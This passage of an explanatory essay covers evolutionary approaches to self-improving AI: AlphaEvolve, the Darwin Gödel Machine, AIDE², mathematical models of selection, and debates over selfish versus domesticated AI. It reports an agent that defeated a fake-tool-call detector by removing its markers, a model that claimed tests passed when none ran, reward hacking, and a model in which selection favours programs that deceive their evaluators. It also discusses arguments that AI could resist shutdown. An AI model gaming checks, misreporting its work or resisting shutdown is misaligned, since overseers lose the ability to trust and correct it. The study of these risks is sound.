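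AlphaEvolve often evolved programs that search for a solution, not the solution itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this saves money, because the language model is expensive and the programs it writes can search cheaply. In the problems Novikov and colleagues describe, each search program had a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best solution that the previous best program had found. Passing on a solution this way resembles write-back, although the solution doesn't become part of the program's code.

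### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits programs that users give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

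The system evolved a coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a program that controlled how the model used its tools. The model's weights stayed fixed, and only the program changed. The archive began with one simple agent that could run commands and overwrite whole files. To produce each new agent, the system picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and those with few working offspring, but giving every agent some chance. The parent examined the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new agent then tried a few coding tasks, and agents that did well tried more. Every offspring that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

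Zhang and colleagues produced 80 agents in each experiment. On SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it tried, while the first solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included more precise file editing and the ability to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt.

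The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below are for a sample of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so only the newest working agent becomes a parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

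The archive made the largest difference. Self-improvement helped too, but even when the first agent wrote every edit, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps in the table are probably not just luck.

The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. In Avida, a harmful mutation was also a necessary step in the evolution of EQU. A system that kept only improvements would have lost these lineages.

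Zhang and colleagues say that the improvements also work with other language models. The SWE-bench results clearly support this, since the first agent scored 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

This is very close to Farmer and Belin's giraffe. The parent's failures prompt it to give its offspring a feature that it lacks itself, so it isn't writing back an ability it has acquired. But the agents do not control selection. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed, and Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that people chose the benchmarks, which makes the process a form of breeding.

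### A perfect score for removing the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve a fix for a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's program added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent got up to one point for avoiding this and, if it succeeded, up to one more for using tools.

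Agent 96 scored 1.67 and reduced the problem. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, but it did not solve the problem. Its last edit had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. A comment in the edit mentions only a change of format, so it is unclear whether the edit was meant to defeat the detector, but selection would have favoured it either way. Random mutation can also lead to exploits like this, as when Cicala and colleagues' programs evolved to stop early only during the test.

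### AIDE² and other agents of 2026

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is harder to cheat. Its system, AIDE², evolves a research agent whose job is to improve other code, such as a program that trains a model. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, but AIDE² keeps a rewrite of the agent only if the code the new version produces does better on hidden data. Every agent also gets the same budget, so a rewrite cannot win just by using more computation.

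In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Two other runs accepted two and four. The researchers then compared the first and last agents of the main run with an agent their company had developed over two years. Only the results in the first row of the table affected selection.

| Measure | First agent | Last agent | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden grade | 0.703 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
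| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Reward hacking (lower is better) | 55% | 32% | 39% |

The last agent did much better than the human-designed one in programming contests and weather forecasting, and about as well on the other two benchmarks. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Here it meant speeding up a piece of code in isolation when the code lost most of that gain, or crashed, in real use. The rate is the share of 38 cases in which this happened, which is about 12 cases for the last agent, 15 for the human-designed one and 21 for the first agent. A difference of three cases is weak evidence of an advantage over human design. The fall from 21 to 12 is stronger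 evidence of improvement, although Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused it.

About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible scores. AIDE² could have accepted them if it had used those scores, rather than the hidden data, to decide.

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. But the human-designed agent wrote all 99 rewrites in the main run, as in the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine where the first agent writes every edit. To test whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents, the researchers let an agent from the middle of the run take over the rewriting. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent did the rewriting. They consider the result inconclusive.

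The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides evolution by a measure of whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). Under this measure, an agent with a mediocre score can still be a good parent. Another system, *Infinity Machine* (2026), can edit much of its own code, but all its discoveries so far have come from the version that people wrote.

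### How far foresight replaces selection

Design has a great advantage over random mutation because it can make many changes at once. Avida's populations never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions, but Lenski and colleagues could write a program for it by hand. A language model can also write such a program directly when it can predict roughly what the finished code should look like.

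Most proposals still fail. AIDE² tried about 14 rewrites for each one it accepted. Only 51.3% of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could still edit code. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is hard to predict what will help because a new tool may be useful to one language model and confuse another.

Even the most capable systems explore many alternatives. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, about 10,000 agents tried different approaches for 88 hours and built on the promising ones, then spent another 17 hours putting the solution into a form that a computer could check. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) had described language models alone as unlikely to make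 substantial advances in very large search spaces. That now looks too pessimistic, but the models still needed a large search and a reliable check.

Better foresight mainly reduces the number of tests needed, and testing can take more resources than any other step. In AIDE², testing a rewrite took far more resources than proposing it. Some systems therefore use a language model to screen proposals and test only the most promising. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a judge biased toward familiar edits can eliminate the unusual lineages that an archive is supposed to preserve.

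The tests are also noisy. The seven accepted rewrites raised AIDE²'s grade by an average of 0.011 each, while Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as too small to distinguish from chance. A rewrite that scores well by luck can therefore become the ancestor of every later version, much as drift can make a useless variant common. Useless code can spread along with useful code. The last agent contained a rule for rejecting lucky high scores, but the researchers found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose.

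### Whether models propose the same ideas

A language model learns from what people have written, so it may keep suggesting what people have already tried. Srikanth and colleagues list ten kinds of rejected rewrite and match nine of them to known methods, such as majority voting. Human engineers would probably have suggested many of the same rewrites. But it seems unlikely that an engineer or a language model would try to improve a program in Tierra by cutting out its copying routine, which is how the first successful parasite arose.

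Having similar ideas is an advantage when the ideas are good. In weather forecasting, two of the evolved agents found the same family of changes in every run, and their results hardly varied. The first agent and the human-designed one each found a comparable solution in at most one of three runs. But a whole population can also settle on an idea that is only fairly good, as populations with write-back sometimes did.

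The designers of these systems therefore deliberately preserve variety. AlphaEvolve randomly varies the wording of its prompts and divides its programs among partly separate populations. It also scores programs in several ways, because programs that do well by different standards tend to work differently.

AIDE² arrived at a similar approach. The first agent always built on its best solution so far, and in one programming contest nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The last agent keeps solutions in five styles, from cautious changes to complete rewrites. In 30% of its steps it picks a style at random, favoring those that have scored well, and every fifth step it continues its best solution in a different style.

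## How much faster inherited learning makes adaptation, and towards what target

AIDE² selects among rewrites, and each accepted rewrite passes its improvements on, so its results cannot show how much selection and inheritance each contribute to its speed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, November 2026) separates the two in a mathematical model. It compares a population that adapts by selection alone, one whose members also inherit what their parents learned, and one whose members search among variants as well. In the main example, inherited learning cuts the time to adapt from about 145 generations to 22, mostly because the population does not have to wait for a rare variant to spread. This speedup is useful only if the learning is directed at the right target.

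### Two lineages after a change

Each individual in the model chooses between two actions, a and b. In every generation, the environment is in one of two states, and everyone faces the same state. In one state, which occurs with probability p, individuals who chose a have m offspring each and those who chose b have none. The reverse is true in the other state.

The only inherited trait is f, an individual's probability of choosing a. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, the probability that a succeeds. If a succeeds in 60% of generations, 60% of the fastest-growing lineage's members choose a. A lineage that always chose the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time the other action succeeded.

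Any other lineage loses some growth. The expected loss per generation, in natural logarithms, is

loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. For each outcome, one divides the true probability by the assumed one and takes the logarithm, then averages the logarithms, weighting each by its true probability. The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Here the true probabilities are how often each action succeeds, and the assumed ones are how often the lineage chooses it.

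If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, the loss is 0.081, so the lineage's growth factor per generation is about 7.8% smaller than the best lineage's. Raising f to 0.5 halves the gap between f and p and cuts the loss to 0.020, about a quarter as much, because near the optimum the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

Lo and Zhao then change the environment once and for all, so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has an f of 0.6, and the rest still have the old optimum of 0.4. The loss of the whole population depends only on its average f, which can move towards 0.6 in three ways:

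- Selection alone (Darwinian): the unsuited lineage keeps its f of 0.4, and the average rises only because the adapted lineage leaves more offspring.
- Inherited learning (Lamarckian): the unsuited lineage also closes a share λ of its remaining gap in every generation. With λ at 0.1, its f goes from 0.400 to 0.420 and then to 0.438.
- Search (which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution): before learning, the unsuited lineage generates n variants. Each closes a random share of the gap, between zero and a maximum ρ. An outside evaluator keeps the variant closest to 0.6, which then learns as before.

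In the long run, the loss shrinks exponentially in all three cases. The example below uses a single variant and a ρ of 0.5.

| | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Fall in the loss per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.162 | 15% |
| With inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 19% |
| With learning and search | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 56% |

Δ is the adapted lineage's initial growth advantage, which is 0.081 in the example. G measures on a logarithmic scale how much of the gap the best variant closes on average, and is 0.307 here.

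The factor of 2 appears throughout because the loss depends on the square of the gap between the population's average and the optimum. Under selection alone, the share of unsuited individuals eventually shrinks by a factor of e^−Δ per generation, and the gap shrinks with it, so the loss falls at a rate of 2Δ. Inherited learning multiplies the gap by 1 − λ each generation, so the loss falls at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ).

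### Why selection alone has to wait

Selection alone and inherited learning have similar long-run rates, but their times to adapt differ greatly. Lo and Zhao simulated the example 200,000 times and counted the generations until the loss fell to a given share of its initial value.

| Remaining loss | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and one variant | With learning and ten variants |
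|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Under selection alone, most of this time passes before adapted individuals become the majority. The ratio of adapted to unsuited individuals grows by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, when a succeeds and shrinks by the same factor when b succeeds. Since a succeeds in 60% of generations and b in 40%, the ratio grows by a net factor of 1.5 every five generations on average. It starts at 1 to 9,999, so adapted individuals need 23 of these net increases, or 115 generations, to outnumber unsuited ones. Six more increases, or 30 generations, bring the loss below 1%.

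Selection is not especially slow once the adapted lineage is common. It then takes 35 generations to reduce the loss from 10% of its initial value to 0.1%, compared with 22 for inherited learning.

Lo and Zhao call the initial delay the seed penalty. If the adapted lineage starts ten times rarer, selection alone needs about 28 more generations, and if no individuals are adapted, selection has nothing to spread. Inherited learning has no such penalty because the unsuited lineage improves itself. That lineage closes 90% of its gap in 22 generations, which cuts the loss to about 1%, whether or not any adapted individuals exist.

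The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on starting with one adapted individual in 10,000. If one in ten had been adapted at the start, selection alone would have needed only about 60 generations.

### Weak learning can be worse than none

Inherited learning has the higher long-run rate only if

λ > 1 − e^−Δ

In the example, the threshold is 0.078, so learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap. The unsuited lineage loses the same share of its growth per generation.

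If λ is only 0.01, the population takes 223 generations to cut its loss to 1%, which is longer than with selection alone, even though selection still operates. The unsuited lineage slowly improves, so the adapted lineage loses its advantage before it becomes common. According to the model's equations, the adapted lineage typically grows from 0.01% of the population to only about 0.6%, and the rest of the population has to reach the optimum through its own slow improvement.

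But the threshold applies to the very long run and is stricter than most practical purposes require. With λ at 0.05, inherited learning still cuts the loss to 1% of its initial value in about 45 generations. Selection alone would overtake it only once the loss had fallen below a ten-trillionth of that value.

### What search adds

The time falls from 22 generations to 6.2 with a single variant, even though the evaluator has nothing to choose from. This is because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves towards the optimum, so one variant amounts to a second round of learning that closes a quarter of the gap on average. Inherited learning with λ at 0.34 would have the same long-run rate. Choosing helps only when there are more variants, and the time then falls to 4.1 generations with five, 3.9 with ten and about 3.7 with twenty.

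These gains level off because no variant in the example can close more than half of the gap, which limits G to 0.693 however many variants there are. If a variant could close the whole gap, G with n variants would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. That sum has no limit, but it grows slowly, from 2.9 with ten variants to 9.8 with 10,000.

Lo and Zhao also work out how many variants an agent should generate to adapt with the fewest resources. Suppose that each variant takes 5% as many resources as a round of learning and λ is 0.1. The best number is nine if a variant can close the whole gap, five if it can close half and none if it can close only 0.5%, so the agent should search less when the problem is harder. These numbers also give the fastest adaptation in real time if the agent must test variants one after another and each one lengthens the generation in the same proportion.

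### Learning towards the wrong target

So far, learning has aimed at the behaviour that succeeds in the environment. Lo and Zhao next suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target, and that search and learning both aim at it. The number of offspring still depends on the real environment. They prove that:

- The loss measured against the evaluator's target shrinks exactly as fast as before, and more variants still speed this up.
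- The real loss of the misled lineage settles at a value above zero, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real optimum and the target.
- The population as a whole eventually recovers, because the adapted lineage outgrows the misled one. The smaller the remaining loss, the longer this takes.

Suppose the target is 0.55 when the real optimum is 0.60. With one variant per generation, the misled lineage gets close to 0.55 in about six generations, and from then on it loses 0.5% of its growth per generation. The adapted lineage has so small an advantage that it needs about 1,800 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to half of the population. The same calculation for other targets gives:

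| Evaluator's target | Growth lost per generation after learning | Generations until half the population is adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.02% | about 44,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.5% | about 1,800 |
| 0.50 | 2% | about 460 |
| 0.30 | 17% | about 50 |

An almost correct target still helps, since the unsuited lineage would lose 7.8% of its growth if it learned nothing. Small errors do little harm per generation but last a very long time. With a target of 0.30, the lineage would do better not to learn at all, because its real loss more than doubles even though the evaluator records steady progress. Lo and Zhao compare this to the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that earned a perfect score by removing the markers.

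Selection can correct the error only if some lineage has kept the right behaviour. The adapted lineage in the model never learns from the evaluator, so its f stays at 0.6. If developers trained every lineage on the same flawed test, none would keep the right behaviour for selection to spread.

### What the comparison takes for granted

Several of the model's assumptions favour learning. Learning and variants always move towards their target, whereas AIDE² rejected most of its rewrites. The model has one trait with one optimum, so a population cannot get stuck on a poor solution, whereas some populations with write-back did in experiments. The environment changes only once, so what individuals inherit never goes out of date. The model also has no mutation, which puts selection alone at a disadvantage, because a mutation could introduce the right behaviour into a population that lacked it.

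Another assumption is that λ stays the same in every generation. A system that improves might become better or worse at improving itself further, so this assumption could bias the result in either direction.

Finally, the comparison treats all generations as equally long. In the example, selection alone would be faster in real time if a generation with learning took more than about 6.6 times as long as one without.

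### Fisher's theorem

Lo and Zhao build improvement into their learning rule, whereas the biologist Ronald Fisher derived it from selection itself in 1930. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" equates the rate at which selection raises mean fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, so the more a population's members differ in heritable fitness, the faster selection raises the average.

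The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris derives a version of the theorem from Price's equation by using fitness itself as the trait. As Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows, the change in mean fitness over one generation is

variance in fitness / mean fitness + average change from parent to offspring

where the average is weighted as in Price's equation. With exact copying, only the variance term remains. It cannot be negative, so mean fitness can only rise or stay the same.

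The two self-copying programs from the first section illustrate this. Variant A, with a fitness of 3, made up 10% of the population, and variant B, with a fitness of 2, made up 90%. Mean fitness was 2.1 and the variance was 0.09, so the theorem predicts a rise of 0.09/2.1, or about 0.043. After one round, A made up 14.3% of the population and mean fitness was 2.143, as predicted. Mean fitness stops rising once A has taken over, because no variance is left.

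Fisher's own version does not divide by mean fitness. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that this is correct if fitness means an instantaneous growth rate, as it did for Fisher, but not if it means the number of offspring per generation.

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes the theorem as covering only the part of the change in fitness that comes from changes in how common each gene variant is, with each variant's average effect held fixed. Those effects also change with circumstances, so the theorem does not imply that populations always become fitter. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), Fisher stressed that tougher competition offsets the gains from selection, but later writers almost entirely ignored this.

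Mutation can lower mean fitness and, as in an error catastrophe, can also stop the fittest genotype from winning. Harris gives a formula for populations that mutate around a peak of high fitness. Suppose there are two heritable traits, and one peak has a fitness of 3 but is only as wide as a typical mutation. A population there grows in the long run by a factor of 1.15 per generation, because mutation moves most offspring off the peak. On a peak with a fitness of 2 that is about three times as wide, the factor is 1.46, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

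### Programs that design their successors

An AI system that designs its successor may produce something that has little in common with it, so Harris argues that Fisher's theorem gives little guidance about such systems. In his model, each program designs each possible successor with a probability that depends only on the program. People cannot change these probabilities, but they control fitness, which here means how much computing power they give to a program's descendants.

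Harris arranges the programs in an infinite tree starting from a single ancestor. Lineages never return to an earlier program, whereas DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible.

Fitness does not have to rise in this set-up. If every program designed only one successor, and each successor was slightly worse than the program that designed it, fitness would fall forever. People could not prevent this by choosing the best programs, because each generation would contain only one kind.

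A program's immediate fitness is also a poor predictor of its long-term success. Suppose program X receives enough computing power for three successors, but each of its descendants receives enough for only one. Program Y and all its descendants receive enough for two each. After ten generations, X has three living descendants and Y has 1,024. Harris defines a program's lineage exponent as the average factor by which its lineage multiplies per generation in the long run, which is 1 for X and 2 for Y. A program's exponent is never lower than that of any of its descendants, because its lineage includes theirs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly evaluates an agent by its whole clade.

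Harris adds two conditions to guarantee that fitness rises. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Harris proves that mean fitness then approaches the highest level that any chain of designs can reach. Once a good program appears, its locked copies preserve its fitness even if all its other successors are worse, and they outgrow the copies of less fit programs.

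Under the weaker condition that each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, mean fitness may keep fluctuating. Its long-run geometric average cannot fall below η times the highest reachable fitness, but if η is 10%, that guarantees only a tenth of the maximum.

AIDE² has a safeguard similar to locking, because it keeps its current agent until a rewrite gets a better grade. The selection described by Fisher's theorem can improve a population only up to the best variant it already contains, whereas locking lets the population keep gains from new designs.

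Harris's proof also implies that locked copies eventually make up almost the entire population. Nearly all programs will then have stopped designing anything new, much like Hintze's networks that stopped mutating. Another difficulty is that the model allows fractions of a program, so even a design with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing exists in some tiny amount and can grow. With a limited number of computers, the best reachable program might never appear.

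Without an upper limit on fitness, the guarantee fails even with locking. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors, many of which do not work, make up nearly the whole next generation. If this keeps happening, a large share of the population can have a fitness of zero at any given time, even while the average reaches higher and higher values.

### When deception raises fitness

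When human judgement affects how computing power is allocated, a program can gain by seeming better than it is. Harris models this by making fitness the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both parts.

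For example, suppose capability can contribute at most 5 to a program's fitness and deception at most 2. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 5, and an equally capable program that is also as deceptive as possible has a fitness of 7. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so after ten generations it is about 29 times as high. In this model, selection favours programs that are both capable and deceptive, so capability does not protect a population against deception.

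The conclusion depends on the assumption that deception increases fitness. If people detected deceptive programs and cut their computing power, deception would lower fitness, and the same theorem would imply that it disappears. If deceptive programs were worse at designing capable successors, programs might be unable to reach both maximum capability and maximum deception at once, and the proof would no longer apply.

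Harris suggests that people could allocate computing power to programs by their performance on well-defined computational tasks, without a human judge. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tasks, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. This seems a real but limited gain, because much of what people want from an AI system is hard to turn into such a task.

High average fitness also does not rule out disaster. If a single badly behaved program could cause a catastrophe, having almost all the others close to maximum fitness would not help much.

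The programs in Harris's model do not communicate, react to what people do, or combine code from several parents, so the model does not cover merging AI models.

### How long a generation takes

Both models measure time in generations, and the length of a generation varies widely in practice. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At three months per generation, the 22 generations in Lo and Zhao's example would take five and a half years, and the 6.2 generations with search would take about a year and a half. AIDE² took only about two hours per rewrite and a little over a day per accepted rewrite, because it changed the program around a language model, not the model's weights.

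Training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020. It expects developers to have little reason to train for more than about nine months, a limit that the trend would reach around 2027. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones.

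The need to retrain slows self-improvement but does not necessarily stop it from accelerating. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers a future in which AI does all AI research. It estimates that AI software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Training would also have to become twice as fast, which developers could achieve by using a sixth doubling to shorten the run instead of making the model more capable. Acceleration would then take about 20% longer.

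Forethought found a larger delay in a simulation where full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. With typical settings, progress became unlimited after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. When the first training run took 30 days instead, progress with retraining became unlimited after 10 months. Real progress can't be unlimited, so these numbers are mainly useful for comparing the scenarios.

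Chan and colleagues point out that developers can avoid much of this delay by improving an existing model instead of starting again. Fine-tuning a copy of a model therefore shortens the time between generations, as well as passing on what the model learned. It is unclear how far repeated fine-tuning can go before a developer needs a new base model.

Computing power sets another limit, because researchers need it for experiments as well as training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on computing power for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that finding out what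 to train takes far more computing power than training it.

More capable AI researchers could make better use of the same experiments. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that, with full automation, AI research ability would grow faster than improvements became harder to find. If nothing else held progress back, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But a lack of computing power could well hold it back. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce this acceleration. Researchers do not yet know whether experiments have to grow this way.

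Evaluation may be the hardest limit to remove. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that self-improvement could stall or quickly degenerate if feedback and evaluation cannot grow as fast as the systems they judge. AI agents can quickly test a change to a training program, but testing a new idea in biology may require slow and expensive laboratory work.

Lo and Zhao's evaluator always identifies the best variant, however small the differences are. Real tests contain random error, and halving that error takes about four times as many test runs. As a system approaches its limit, improvements tend to get smaller, so telling them from lucky scores takes more and more computing power. Srikanth and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents. Random error built up at both levels of the experiment, and the additional runs needed to settle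 the question would have been too expensive.

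## Who decides which AI systems are copied, and which traits spread

In Lo and Zhao's model, one evaluator set the target for everyone. Real AI systems have to satisfy many people, including the developers who release them, the companies that buy them and the users who keep or abandon them. Researchers disagree about which traits will spread as a result. Some expect competition to produce selfish AI, and others expect people to breed obedient AI, much as they bred dogs.

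### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if nobody wanted them to be.

Selfish behaviour, in this sense, spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others. It requires no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A male that cared for all cubs equally would father fewer of his own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word "selfish" to traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense.

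Companies choose how tightly to constrain their agents, and competition can favor looser constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents mostly behave alike, but only the rival's can profit from violations that would go unnoticed. If the rival prospers, other companies copy its agent. Hendrycks also expects companies to drop human checks once an agent has gone months without needing correction. One careful developer can't prevent this, because customers will go to developers with less careful agents.

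An agent could also gain copies by seeming more useful than it is, by acquiring resources, or by becoming hard to switch off. A company is less likely to shut down a system that its daily operations depend on.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and cites the shift from IBM's Deep Blue to neural networks as evidence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following rules that people could inspect. The neural networks that replaced such programs are more capable but much harder to understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the programs became more selfish.

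Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also too broad to support his conclusion. He says that an AI system that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly, although it may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Selection will plausibly favour AI that owners like to copy, but this doesn't show that it will favour AI that resists its owners.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that a conclusion as extreme as natural selection favoring AIs over humans needs an explicit model. He wanted the model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to assume that people can offer AI systems incentives, as employers do with staff whose work they cannot fully observe. An AI system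 that did no work under such an arrangement would attract no further investment and so would leave fewer copies.

### Breeding AI like dogs

The fullest reply to Hendrycks came in 2025 from the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. For many breeds, people chose meek and obedient animals, and killed the aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing. Over many generations, this selection made the dogs less selfish towards people.

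Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that selection will act on AI. But his claim that selection favours selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a result in mind.

One test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill, much as people have bred some dogs to fight.

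AI development also differs from typical Darwinian evolution because engineers make large changes and can partly predict their effects, and because companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes lines of descent. These differences make the process less Darwinian on Godfrey-Smith's scale, but which traits spread still depends on what the people in charge select for.

Competition might still push all companies to cut corners and unintentionally breed selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich respond that other risky technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete for customers, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators require it. Security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to lower its safety standards.

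Aviation is a favourable example because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, whereas a company that buys an AI agent may profit from it even if its mistakes harm other people. Boudry and Friederich do make their conclusion conditional on regulation, liability and consumers' wish for safety. They also concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor, and that its makers understand it less well.

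They think people can still guide selection despite this lack of understanding, since farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But some of the potatoes people bred were poisonous, so people who select for traits they can see may also get a harmful one they did not choose.

An AI system "goes feral" when it reproduces without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably evolve to preserve themselves and to resist anyone who tried to switch them off. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, explains that domestication can make organisms worse at surviving in the wild, but some still return there successfully.

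According to Boudry and Friederich, an AI system intelligent enough to plan its own successors would be an exception, because it would select with foresight, as people do. They are right, but this offers people little reassurance. Dogs became gentle because people chose which ones to breed, and an AI system might choose its successors by other criteria.

### Breeder and ecosystem selection

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry considers this much the same as his distinction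 between domesticated and feral AI. The Nashville timetables are an example of a breeder scenario, and Tierra, which ran inside one computer, is a small example of an ecosystem scenario.

The three researchers think the comparison with dogs is falsely reassuring. As Boudry summarizes their objection, breeders selected animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste or the size of corn stalks, which made no difference to human control. Developers, however, select AI for intelligence. People can control other species largely because people are more intelligent, so this selection could weaken human control.

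Boudry replies that people have bred chess programs for decades without losing control of them, although the programs now play far better than any human. But chess programs are weak evidence, because a good chess move has no effect on who copies the program. An agent's ability to write software and persuade people could affect whether it is copied. Boudry makes a stronger point when he says that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape control. Selection would produce that desire only if agents that tried to escape left more copies than agents that did not.

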